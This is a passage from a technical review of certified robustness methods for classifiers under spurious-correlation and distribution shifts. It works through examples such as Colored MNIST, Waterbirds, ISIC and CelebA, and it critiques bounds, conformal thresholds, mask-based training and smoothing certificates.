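The proof treats each distribution as a unit vector whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The sum in the formula is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Weber and colleagues add a third vector by multiplying each coordinate of the training vector by how well the classifier does on that example. The inner products of the three vectors form a Gram matrix, whose determinant is the square of the volume they span and so can't be negative. Only one entry of the matrix is unknown, and keeping the determinant nonnegative limits its value, which gives a bound on the error at test time.

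If ε is the training error and ρ is the largest Hellinger distance allowed, the bound is

test error ≤ ε + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

It holds as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √ε.

The formula is easier to read in terms of angles. Let a be the angle whose cosine is 1 − ρ², which represents the shift, and let b be the angle whose sine is √ε, which represents the training error. The right-hand side then equals sin²(a + b), and the condition on ρ means that a + b is at most 90 degrees.

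The worst test distribution makes all misclassified examples more frequent by one factor and all others less frequent by another. If the classifier makes any errors in training, this distribution reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without more information. But the bound is the same for every classifier with the same training error, whatever features it uses.

### What the bound certifies on Colored MNIST

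Weber and colleagues tested the bound on a version of Colored MNIST in which color completely determines the label. In training, digits 0–4 are green and digits 5–9 are red. At test time, the colors are swapped. Their classifier separated the training classes perfectly but failed on the recolored digits. They then mixed the two distributions, with a share γ of training data.

No example occurs in both distributions, so only the training share contributes to the sum in the Hellinger distance. The sum is √γ, which gives H² = 1 − √γ. With a training error of zero, only the last term of the bound remains:

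ρ²(2 − ρ²) = 1 − (1 − ρ²)² = 1 − γ.

The bound equals the error of a classifier that fails on every recolored digit. If 30% of the test images have the new colors, the bound is 30%. A classifier that used only shape could also have zero training error, and it would get the same bound even though recoloring would not affect it.

The original Colored MNIST gives a less extreme case. Take the training domain in which color agrees with the label 90% of the time, and let agreement fall to 10%. The images within each group stay the same, so the distance depends only on the shares of aligned and conflicting examples:

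H² = 1 − (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9)) = 0.4.

A color-only classifier has a training error of 0.1. The three terms of the bound are 0.1, 0.288 and 0.512, which add up to 0.90. The classifier's true error after the shift is also 0.90.

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller shifts and adds a shape-only classifier, which is wrong on 25% of the images in every domain because of the label flips.

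| Color agreement at test time | H² | Color only: true error | Color only: bound | Shape only: true error | Shape only: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 0.03 | 30% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| 30% | 0.22 | 70% | 70% | 25% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 90% | 90% | 25% | 99% |

The bound is tight for the color-only classifier at every level of agreement, and it certifies that classifier's failure. It is valid but very loose for the shape-only classifier. A developer who chose the model with the lower bound would therefore choose the color-only classifier, which fails.

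The shape-only classifier gets the higher bound because the certificate covers every shift of the given size, including one that leaves color unchanged and makes digits with flipped labels much more common. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap for cases where only one kind of shift is expected. If only the groups' shares can change, measuring the error in each group gives a much better guarantee, which is 25% for the shape-only classifier at any level of agreement.

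### Where the distance comes from

The bound is only as reliable as the value of ρ, which must be measured or assumed. Anyone with enough labeled test data to measure ρ could measure the test error directly and would not need the bound.

Unlabeled test images are enough in principle to estimate the Hellinger distance if each image has the same label probabilities before and after the shift. This holds in the version that Weber and colleagues used, because shape always determines the label there. They note, however, that estimating the distance from realistic data is still largely an open problem.

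The condition fails in the original Colored MNIST, and the distance measured on unlabeled images understates the shift because the images show shape and color but not the flipped labels. Shape and color point to the same label on 70% of the images before the shift and 30% after it, which gives an H² of only 0.08. With this distance, the bound on the color-only classifier's error would be 45%, half the true error.

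The training error is also estimated from a finite sample, so Weber and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error and state their bounds with 99% confidence. Their published formula seems to omit a term, because at a distance of zero it returns the measured error, which can't be a 99% upper bound on the true error. With the term restored, a classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 images has an error bound of about 54% when half the test images have new colors, compared with 50% for unlimited data.

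The method's main strength is its generality. Earlier certificates based on another distance required smooth networks and became looser as the networks grew. Weber and colleagues used their method to compute bounds for image classifiers on ImageNet and for language models on reviews and sentence pairs. They also drew 100,000 random changes in class frequency for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews, and the measured errors stayed within the bounds.

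### Random colors instead of random pixels

The Hellinger distance suits correlation shifts, in which the same examples occur with different frequencies. If the test data contain only examples that never occur in training, H is 1 and the bound is useless. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this version, an example's image can change but not its label.

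The classifier makes one random change to each image and then runs the base classifier once. A three-step proof shows that its accuracy can't fall far.

1. Pair each training example with the test example it moves to.
2. Compare the random images produced from the two members of a pair. If the random change is Gaussian noise and the members are a distance d apart, accuracy on them differs by at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.
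3. Average over all pairs. This function flattens as d grows, so the average difference is no larger than the function's value at the average distance.

Accuracy falls by at most 2Φ(W/(2σ)) − 1, where W is the Wasserstein distance. The method needs only one noisy copy of each image, unlike CERTIFY, because it guarantees overall accuracy and not the prediction for any particular image.

With noise on the pixels, this guarantee is useless for Colored MNIST. Lowering the agreement between color and label from 90% to 10% means recoloring 80% of the images. At 14 × 14 pixels, each red digit is about 6.6 away from its green copy, so the average distance is about 5.3. To guarantee that accuracy falls by at most 20 points, σ would have to be above 10, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

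Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the noise to the parameters of a transformation. Their color shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to that channel's parameter, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Applying two shifts in a row is the same as applying one shift with their parameters added together. They can therefore measure distance by the parameters instead of the change in pixels. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of length √2, or about 1.4, for every image. With parameter noise of σ = 10, one of the levels they used, a distribution shift of that average length lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points.

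They also found random changes for which the guarantee doesn't weaken as the shift grows. One picks a color channel at random, rescales it so its highest value is 1, and sets the other two to zero. The rescaling cancels any earlier color shift, so an image and its color-shifted copy produce the same random images. On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for color shifts of any size. Rotating all hues by a random angle gave 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.

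Random channel selection would not work on Colored MNIST as it stands. A red digit's green channel is zero everywhere, so rescaling the channels cannot turn a red digit into a green one. The distance between them is therefore infinite, and the theorem doesn't apply. Selecting an empty channel also produces a blank image, while selecting the channel with the digit still reveals the color through that channel's position. One could always select the channel with the digit and copy it to a fixed position, but this amounts to converting the image to grayscale, which removes color without any randomness.

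The hue method should work, however. Red and green are 120 degrees apart on the color circle, so a hue shift of that size turns a red digit into its green copy. Rotating the hue by a uniformly random angle gives both digits the same distribution of colors. Within each label, color is independent of shape, so the classifier's accuracy would be the same at 90% and 10% agreement. It could not exceed 75%, the limit for shape alone. Kumar and colleagues ran their color experiments on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how close a trained network would come to that limit.

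This approach requires knowing in advance that hue is spurious and having a formula that changes only hue. As with grayscale conversion, no comparable formula exists for backgrounds. Kumar and colleagues leave harder changes, such as weather and facial expressions, to future work.

### Prediction sets with a threshold for each group

As in the two-feature model, changing the groups' shares can alter averages over all the data but nothing measured within a single group. This also applies to statistical guarantees on quantities other than accuracy, including those from conformal prediction.

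A conformal predictor returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, often 90%. It works as follows.

1. Score each possible label of an image, with higher scores for labels to which the model gives less probability.
2. On labeled images held out from training, find the threshold that 90% of the true labels' scores do not exceed.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

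Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. The 90% guarantee is an average, so coverage for a small group can fall far below it. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, show this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. They used a standard classifier built on features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. With one threshold for all groups, its sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of the water birds on land, which made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold.

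A separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without any change to the model. Each group is a combination of label and background. The label is unknown at test time, so the method tries each label with the image's background and uses the threshold for that group to decide whether the label enters the set. This requires the background as an input. When Octadion and colleagues predicted the background from the image, worst-group coverage stayed within two points in 30 of 34 combinations of model, data set and training method.

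Their results for each group, averaged over several training methods, are enough to compute overall coverage for any mixture of groups. The table shows this coverage for the CLIP features. The last row is outside the range they tested and relies on the images within each group staying the same.

| Share of birds on a matching background | One shared threshold | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
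| 95% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% | 90% |
| 5% | 81% | 91% |

The shared threshold no longer guarantees 90% coverage after the shift because poorly covered groups make up more of the data. Separate thresholds cover each group at about 90%, so they also cover any mixture of the groups at about 90%.

Worst-group coverage hardly changed when Octadion and colleagues lowered the share of matching backgrounds from 95% to 50%. It varied by at most 3.7 points with a shared threshold and 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Separate thresholds therefore raise worst-group coverage but don't make it much more stable. They gave worst-group coverage of 86% to 88%, slightly under the target. A simulated procedure with exactly the right coverage gave similar values, so taking the lowest of four noisy measurements explains most of this shortfall.

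The training method mattered much less than the thresholds. It changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

A classifier can have good coverage without being useful. A color-only classifier on Colored MNIST gives every red digit the same probabilities. To cover the red digits whose label conflicts with their color, the threshold for that group must admit the label to which the classifier assigns low probability, so every set contains both labels. Coverage is 100% before and after the shift, but the sets carry no information. The effect is milder on Waterbirds, where the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels with CLIP features and standard training.

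Even so, a prediction set with both labels is less dangerous than a wrong answer with a large certified radius, because the user can see that neither label has been ruled out. Octadion and colleagues did not test changes within groups, such as new kinds of birds or a new camera, and a threshold chosen on the old images has no guarantee under those changes.

### Fairness audits over a range of distributions

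A fairness measure can also show that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Equalized odds requires a classifier to give a positive answer equally often for groups of people who share a label but differ in an attribute such as gender. If color is the attribute, a color-only classifier on Colored MNIST answers 1 for every red digit with label 1 and for no green digit with that label. This gap of 100 percentage points is the largest possible, and it is the same in every domain, including those where the classifier's accuracy is 90%. The gap is only informative alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has a gap of zero.

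Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, bound such gaps over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. Only an example's features can change, with its label and attribute held fixed. They prove that every distribution within this distance has the same group shares as the original data. A correlation shift changes these shares, so it falls outside the certified range, however large that range is.

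The shift does not change the equalized-odds gap anyway, since each rate in it concerns a single group. It does change the demographic parity gap, which they also study, because demographic parity compares how often the classifier gives a positive answer for each value of the attribute, whatever the true label. If color agrees with the label 90% of the time, a perfectly accurate classifier answers 1 for 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones, a gap of 80 points. At 50% agreement, the same classifier has a gap of zero.

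Whether the certified bound on equalized odds also holds when group shares change depends on how the audit limits the movement of examples. If no example may move farther than δ, the bound depends only on the distributions within the groups, so it holds for any group shares.

If the audit limits only the average movement, a small group can move farther than a large one. For example, suppose only one group moves and the average squared distance can be at most δ². A group with 45% of the data can then move by about 1.5δ, and one with 5% by about 4.5δ. If a group shrinks from 45% to 5%, the old certificate doesn't cover all the movement that the same limit now allows.

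Small groups also make it harder to get a certificate. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a simplified condition in which the gap can grow by up to the share of examples within δ of the decision boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the data. If 1% of the examples are that close, the gap can grow by up to 2 points when the smaller group has half the data and 40 points when it has 2.5%.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the audit on credit data by training 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 people. The certified worst case usually exceeded the gap in the full data set, as intended, while the gap measured on a sample alone was unreliable. These tests covered sampling error but not a reversed correlation.

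### Certificates that hold on average

The low-compute robustness certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues hold only on average over inputs like those in the calibration sample, so they no longer hold when group shares change. They allow at most 5% false approvals, in which the test approves an input even though a perturbation within the radius has changed the prediction.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of the images, and certified accuracy was 48.5%. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well within the limit. The approval took one run of the model, and finding the label took another 50.

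If conflicting examples make up 10% of the calibration sample, half of them could be false approvals without breaking the 5% limit. If their share then rises to 90%, the overall false approval rate could reach 45%. Conflicting examples are likely candidates for false approval because they often lie near the decision boundary of a classifier that uses both features. The guarantee doesn't rule out a rate this high, though the actual increase may be much smaller because the test approves only confident predictions and would probably reject many of these examples.

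Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs after a shift, which requires the computationally intensive certificate only for those inputs. They used 200 to 500 images for calibration, so the amount of computation is modest, but someone has to notice the shift first.

Calibrating by group would avoid this problem. One could find, for each group, the setting that keeps false approvals below 5%, then use the strictest of these settings for every input. The rate would then stay below 5% for any mixture of the groups, and inputs would not need group labels at test time. However, the test would approve fewer inputs, and the calibration images, which currently need no labels, would each need a group label.

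## Certifying that a model ignores the spurious part of an image

Calibrating by group can keep a guarantee valid after a correlation shift, but it doesn't stop the classifier from using the spurious feature. Another kind of certificate targets that feature by covering large changes to an irrelevant part of the image, such as the background, instead of every small change to the whole image. It doesn't cover any changes to the rest of the image.

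A certificate like this would also guarantee accuracy after a shift. Suppose a model gives 80% of held-out photographs the right label, with a proof for each that no change to the background can alter that label. If new photographs show the same kinds of animals on reassigned backgrounds, accuracy on them is at least 80%, apart from sampling error. This holds even if the correlation between animal and background reverses, because the proofs cover the new backgrounds.

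### Masks and interval bounds

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, start from masks that mark the irrelevant pixels of each training image. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus

α · (largest loss over all changes of up to κ to each masked pixel),

where α sets the weight of this term. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, κ = 1 allows any content at all inside the mask. The network needs masks only during training. If they were also available at test time, a developer could simply blank out the marked pixels.

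Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations. The first averages the loss over random changes, and the second uses an attack to search for a harmful change. The third computes an upper bound on the loss by interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

For example, take a network with a core input x1 = 1 and a masked input x2 that can be anything from 0 to 1. Its two hidden units compute

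h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x2),

and it answers A if the score h1 − h2 is positive. The bounds follow in two steps.

1. The unit h1 lies between 1 and 2, and h2 lies between 0 and 1.
2. The lowest possible score is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, or 1 − 1 = 0. The highest is 2 − 0 = 2.

The lower bound is not above zero, so the method fails to certify A, even though x2 cancels out and the score is always 1. Interval propagation does not account for the cancellation because it treats h1 and h2 as if they could reach their extremes independently. If x2 had a weight of 0.2 in both units, the score interval would be 0.8 to 1.2, which is enough to certify A. Training on these bounds therefore favors small weights on masked pixels, even where larger ones would cancel.

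The bounds get looser with each layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks. But the bounds can cover very large changes. Changing half of the values in a 28 × 28 color image by 0.5 each moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 17. This is farther than a red digit is from its green copy, and 18 times the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25.

### Digits, leaves and skin lesions

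An older method, introduced by Ross and colleagues in 2017, penalizes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the masked pixels. This gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes around each training image. In a two-dimensional example by Heo and colleagues, the penalty gave a decision boundary that ran in the right direction at every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, straightened the boundary. Interval bounds gave a nearly straight boundary without weight decay.

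Random noise has a different weakness, which is that averaging over many masked pixels cancels it. Suppose each of D masked pixels equals the label exactly, and one core feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds noise with variance 1 to the masked pixels, the best linear predictor gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). For K = 10, this is 9% with one masked pixel and 99% with 1,000. Heo and colleagues use this example to show a limit of robust training in general, but a worst-case change can move all the pixels in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel that.

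They tested all the methods on three data sets with known spurious features, and only some of the methods on a fourth, Salient ImageNet.

- In their version of Decoy-MNIST, half of each image is a digit and the other half is a color that reveals the label. In the test images, the color matches some other label.
- The plant data set shows healthy and diseased leaves lying in a nutrient solution, which standard networks use as a clue. The test images have a uniform background.
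- ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. About half of the noncancerous ones also show a colorful patch, and no cancerous ones do.

The table gives accuracy on the worst class for the first two data sets and on the worst group for ISIC.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
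| Attack | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Attack and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combination helped most on Decoy-MNIST, where the two methods failed in different ways. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to everything. Its median gradient on the colored half was only 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of its gradient on the digit. With interval bounds, the colored half had only 5% of the digit's gradient, but the gradient itself was large, at 6.7. Even 5% can matter when a new color changes half of the image. Heo and colleagues report that the combined method made both the gradient and the ratio small.

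Two details weaken the Decoy-MNIST result. Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images whose colors were already misleading, which a developer with only training data couldn't do. The gradient penalty's score is also uncertain because the appendix lists at most 36.2% for it across a range of settings, though both scores are far below 95%.

On ISIC, interval bounds improved the worst-group score by raising accuracy on noncancerous lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 68.4%. But accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 67.7%, so the network missed about a third of the cancers instead of a fifth. Accuracy fell because the absence of a patch had been evidence of cancer, and the network lost part of that evidence.

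Heo and colleagues reported accuracy but not how many test images the bounds certify. One of their tests shows that the bounds do not certify every image against all changes to the masked pixels. When they painted over the patches with the image's average color, accuracy on those lesions fell from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds and from 99.0% to 62.2% for the attack method. This edit changes only masked pixels, so accuracy for interval bounds would have stayed at 98.5% if every image had a valid certificate against it. These figures vary by about 17 points between training runs, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

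### Bounding the gradient over a whole region

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) combines the two ideas in a single penalty. It penalizes the largest gradient on the masked pixels over all allowed changes to those pixels, not just the gradient at the training image.

If this gradient has a length of at most δ throughout the region, changing the masked pixels by a distance d changes the score by at most δ·d. This is the Lipschitz argument applied only to the masked pixels, so the network can stay sensitive to the rest of the image. The published proof is longer and assumes that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative, which is false in general. For example, sin(100x)/100 has a slope of at most 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The Lipschitz argument doesn't need this assumption and gives a tighter bound.

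The method has three variants. The random variant samples changes and keeps the worst, and the adversarial variant searches for the worst change step by step. Both can underestimate the maximum. The certified variant computes an upper bound on it by applying interval arithmetic to the network's forward pass and to the backward pass that computes gradients.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy. This version of DecoyMNIST has a small gray patch in one corner, so its scores cannot be compared with those of Heo and colleagues. DecoyDERM adds a colored patch to images of skin lesions.

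| Training method | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Random variant | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial variant | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Certified variant | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

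The certified variant scored best on three of the four data sets. Ghitu and colleagues did not run it on the two larger networks they tested, a ResNet-18 for photographs and the language model BERT. The adversarial variant scored best on both networks.

They also report sensitivity to the spurious and core regions, measured as the average width of the certified interval for the gradient. This width shows how much the gradient might vary when the pixels change, not how far the output can move. On DecoyMNIST, the certified variant scores 0.93 for the spurious region and 39.4 for the core region, while standard training scores 497 and 332.

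A low value therefore does not prove that a network ignores the region. A linear classifier that used only the patch would score exactly zero, because its gradient is the same everywhere. On ISIC, the network with standard training scores 0.42 for the spurious region and the certified variant scores 0.90, although the certified variant has much better worst-group accuracy.

The method's description has the same ambiguity. The loss formula penalizes the length of the gradient, but all three variants are described as measuring how much the gradient changes from its value at the original image. A penalty on change alone would not discourage a linear patch detector, so the accuracy gains suggest that the training also penalized the length in some way.

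### Missing and misplaced masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so Ghitu and colleagues tested what happens with fewer or worse ones. On DecoyMNIST, the certified variant's accuracy held as they removed masks and collapsed only when none were left. Errors in the masks did more harm, especially when the masks were too large, because they also covered core features. Masks that were too small had little effect.

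Weight decay complicates the comparison. When Ghitu and colleagues left it at its usual strength, the older methods scored about the same on DecoyMNIST however many masks they had, so weight decay may account for much of their performance. This would fit Yang and colleagues' results for small artificial patterns, but it may not hold for a background that fills most of the image.

A mask also protects only against the feature it marks. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a network deprived of one spurious feature may rely more on another. For example, a proof about the patch on a skin image would remain valid even if the network started relying on an unmasked ruler.

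### Transformations with a known formula

No mask can separate a digit from its color or an object from its drawing style. But a formula can change some of these features without altering the rest of the image. TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), which Li, Weber and colleagues published in 2021, adds noise to the parameters of such a formula and certifies each image separately. Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to color shifts to bound accuracy over a distribution.

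Brightness is the simplest case. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, apart from clipping at the ends of the range, so the smoothing theorem applies directly to the brightness parameter. With parameter noise of σ = 0.2 and pA = 0.9, the prediction stays the same for any brightness change of up to 0.2 × 1.28, or about 0.26. On a 28 × 28 grayscale image, a change of that size is an ℓ2 distance of about 7.

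Rotations are harder because a computer has to interpolate between pixels. Turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30. TSS therefore checks a dense set of angles and bounds how much the image at any angle in between can differ from the nearest checked image. An ordinary certificate for pixel noise then covers that difference. On ImageNet, 30.4% of the test images kept the right label under every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

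### Directions in a learned latent space

LASSI, a method by Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) for certifying fairness, replaces the formula with a generative model. The model turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, its latent code, and can turn a code back into a picture. Moving the code in one direction might change the skin tone, and in another the apparent age. Certification takes four steps.

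1. Use labeled photographs to find the direction that corresponds to the attribute.
2. Treat all codes within a chosen distance along this direction as versions of the same person.
3. Smooth an encoder, and bound how far apart its outputs for these versions can be.
4. Smooth the classifier that uses those outputs. If its certified radius exceeds the bound from step 3, all versions get the same answer.

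Peychev and colleagues report that LASSI increased certified fairness by up to 90% with little loss of accuracy. LASSI requires someone to name the attribute and label examples of it, whereas GLEAN has to discover the spurious feature by comparing domains.

The proof covers the images the generative model can produce, and no theorem guarantees that these match real variation between people. A correlation in the data can also distort the direction. Suppose the direction for blond hair is the difference between the average code of blond people and that of everyone else. In the CelebA training data of Qiao and colleagues, about 85% of blond people are not smiling, while about 85% of the others are smiling. The direction would then contain about 70% of the difference between a smiling and a serious face, and a classifier that ignored it would lose much of the evidence it needs to recognize smiles.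 Balancing the groups before averaging removes this error.

### Noise shaped by neighboring images

The method in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require anyone to name the feature. For each image, it finds the 500 nearest neighbors in the training data and adds the most smoothing noise in the directions in which those neighbors vary most. Rescaling each direction by its local standard deviation makes the noise equally strong in all of them, so the usual theorem applies. The certified region is an ellipsoid in the original image space.

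On a CelebA smile classifier at σ = 1, Niazi and colleagues' method reached 86% certified accuracy, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. But at the same σ, ordinary noise changes the image about six times as much as their noise does, and the classifier was not retrained on noisy images for either method. They therefore added two controls with noise of the same overall size as theirs. One spreads the noise over all directions, and the other spreads it equally over the neighbors' directions.

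| σ | Ordinary noise | Same size, all directions | Same size, neighbors' directions | Noise shaped by neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 1, most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbors' directions. Shaping it within those directions adds only four points on 100 test images. At σ = 0.5, reducing the size of the noise explains most of the gain. Accuracy also falls at the highest noise levels, so there is still a tradeoff between accuracy and the size of the certified region.

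The sample pictures of altered faces make the certified regions look larger than they are. With 100 noisy copies per image, CERTIFY can return a radius of at most 1.5σ, or 1.5 local standard deviations at σ = 1. With 500 neighbors and nearly as many directions, a typical neighbor is at least 22 local standard deviations away. The certificate therefore covers less than a tenth of the distance to a typical neighboring face. It also doesn't cover any change outside the neighbors' directions, however small.

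The proof also keeps the shape of the noise fixed while the image changes. In practice, a changed image could have different neighbors and therefore different noise, and the certificate doesn't cover the model's answer under that noise.

Niazi and colleagues tested distribution shifts by training on faces without an attribute, such as eyeglasses, and certifying on faces that have it. Each set contained equal numbers of smiling and serious faces, so this was a diversity shift. Certified accuracy fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard.

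A reversed correlation would probably be harder to handle, because the neighbors come from the training data. On Colored MNIST, a red digit and a green one share no bright pixels in either channel, so nearly all the nearest neighbors of a red digit would be red. The noise would then vary the digit's shape but barely change its color, so the certificate would cover changes to the core feature (shape) but not the spurious one (color).

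### Flipping named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of an image, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then uses only those to choose a class. A certificate can therefore be stated in terms people understand. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with standard classifiers, using a generator that can switch individual concepts on and off in its images.

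Smoothing flips each concept at random with probability ρ and counts the classifier's answers. The certificate gives the number of concepts an attacker can flip without changing the most frequent answer. Suppose there are two classes, ρ is 0.1, and the classifier gives the less frequent answer on 5% of the random draws. In the worst case, all of these draws are among the 10% in which one particular concept is flipped, so half of the draws with that flip give the less frequent answer. If an attacker flips this concept, it ends up flipped in 90% of the draws, and the less frequent answer rises to 45%, which is not enough to change the result. If it had started at 6% instead of 5%, it would rise to 54% and become the most frequent answer.

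On CUB, a set of bird photographs with 200 species, the average certified number of flips was at most 0.009 for either kind of model, so almost no picture had a certificate for even one flip. Flipping one random concept changed the answer on 42.7% of pictures for the standard classifier and 45.0% for the concept model, so the low certified numbers are not just due to a weakness of the proof.

On the ten classes of RIVAL10, both kinds of model withstood about 1.8 flips on average at ρ = 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes, the concept model withstood 0.91 flips and the other model 0.83. With ten dissimilar classes, the concept model withstood 0.90 and the other 0.96. Making a model's concepts explicit therefore did not consistently make it more robust.

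The study measures stability more than correctness, because Zhang and colleagues used only generated pictures on which both models agreed and treated their shared answer as correct. If both models relied on the same background, their shared mistakes would count as correct.

For birds, a constant answer may not be desirable. Changing the color of a wing or the shape of a beak can turn one species into another, so a classifier that ignored every flip would have the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. A certificate against correlation shift would cover flips of only the spurious concepts, such as water behind the bird, and someone would still have to decide which concepts are spurious.
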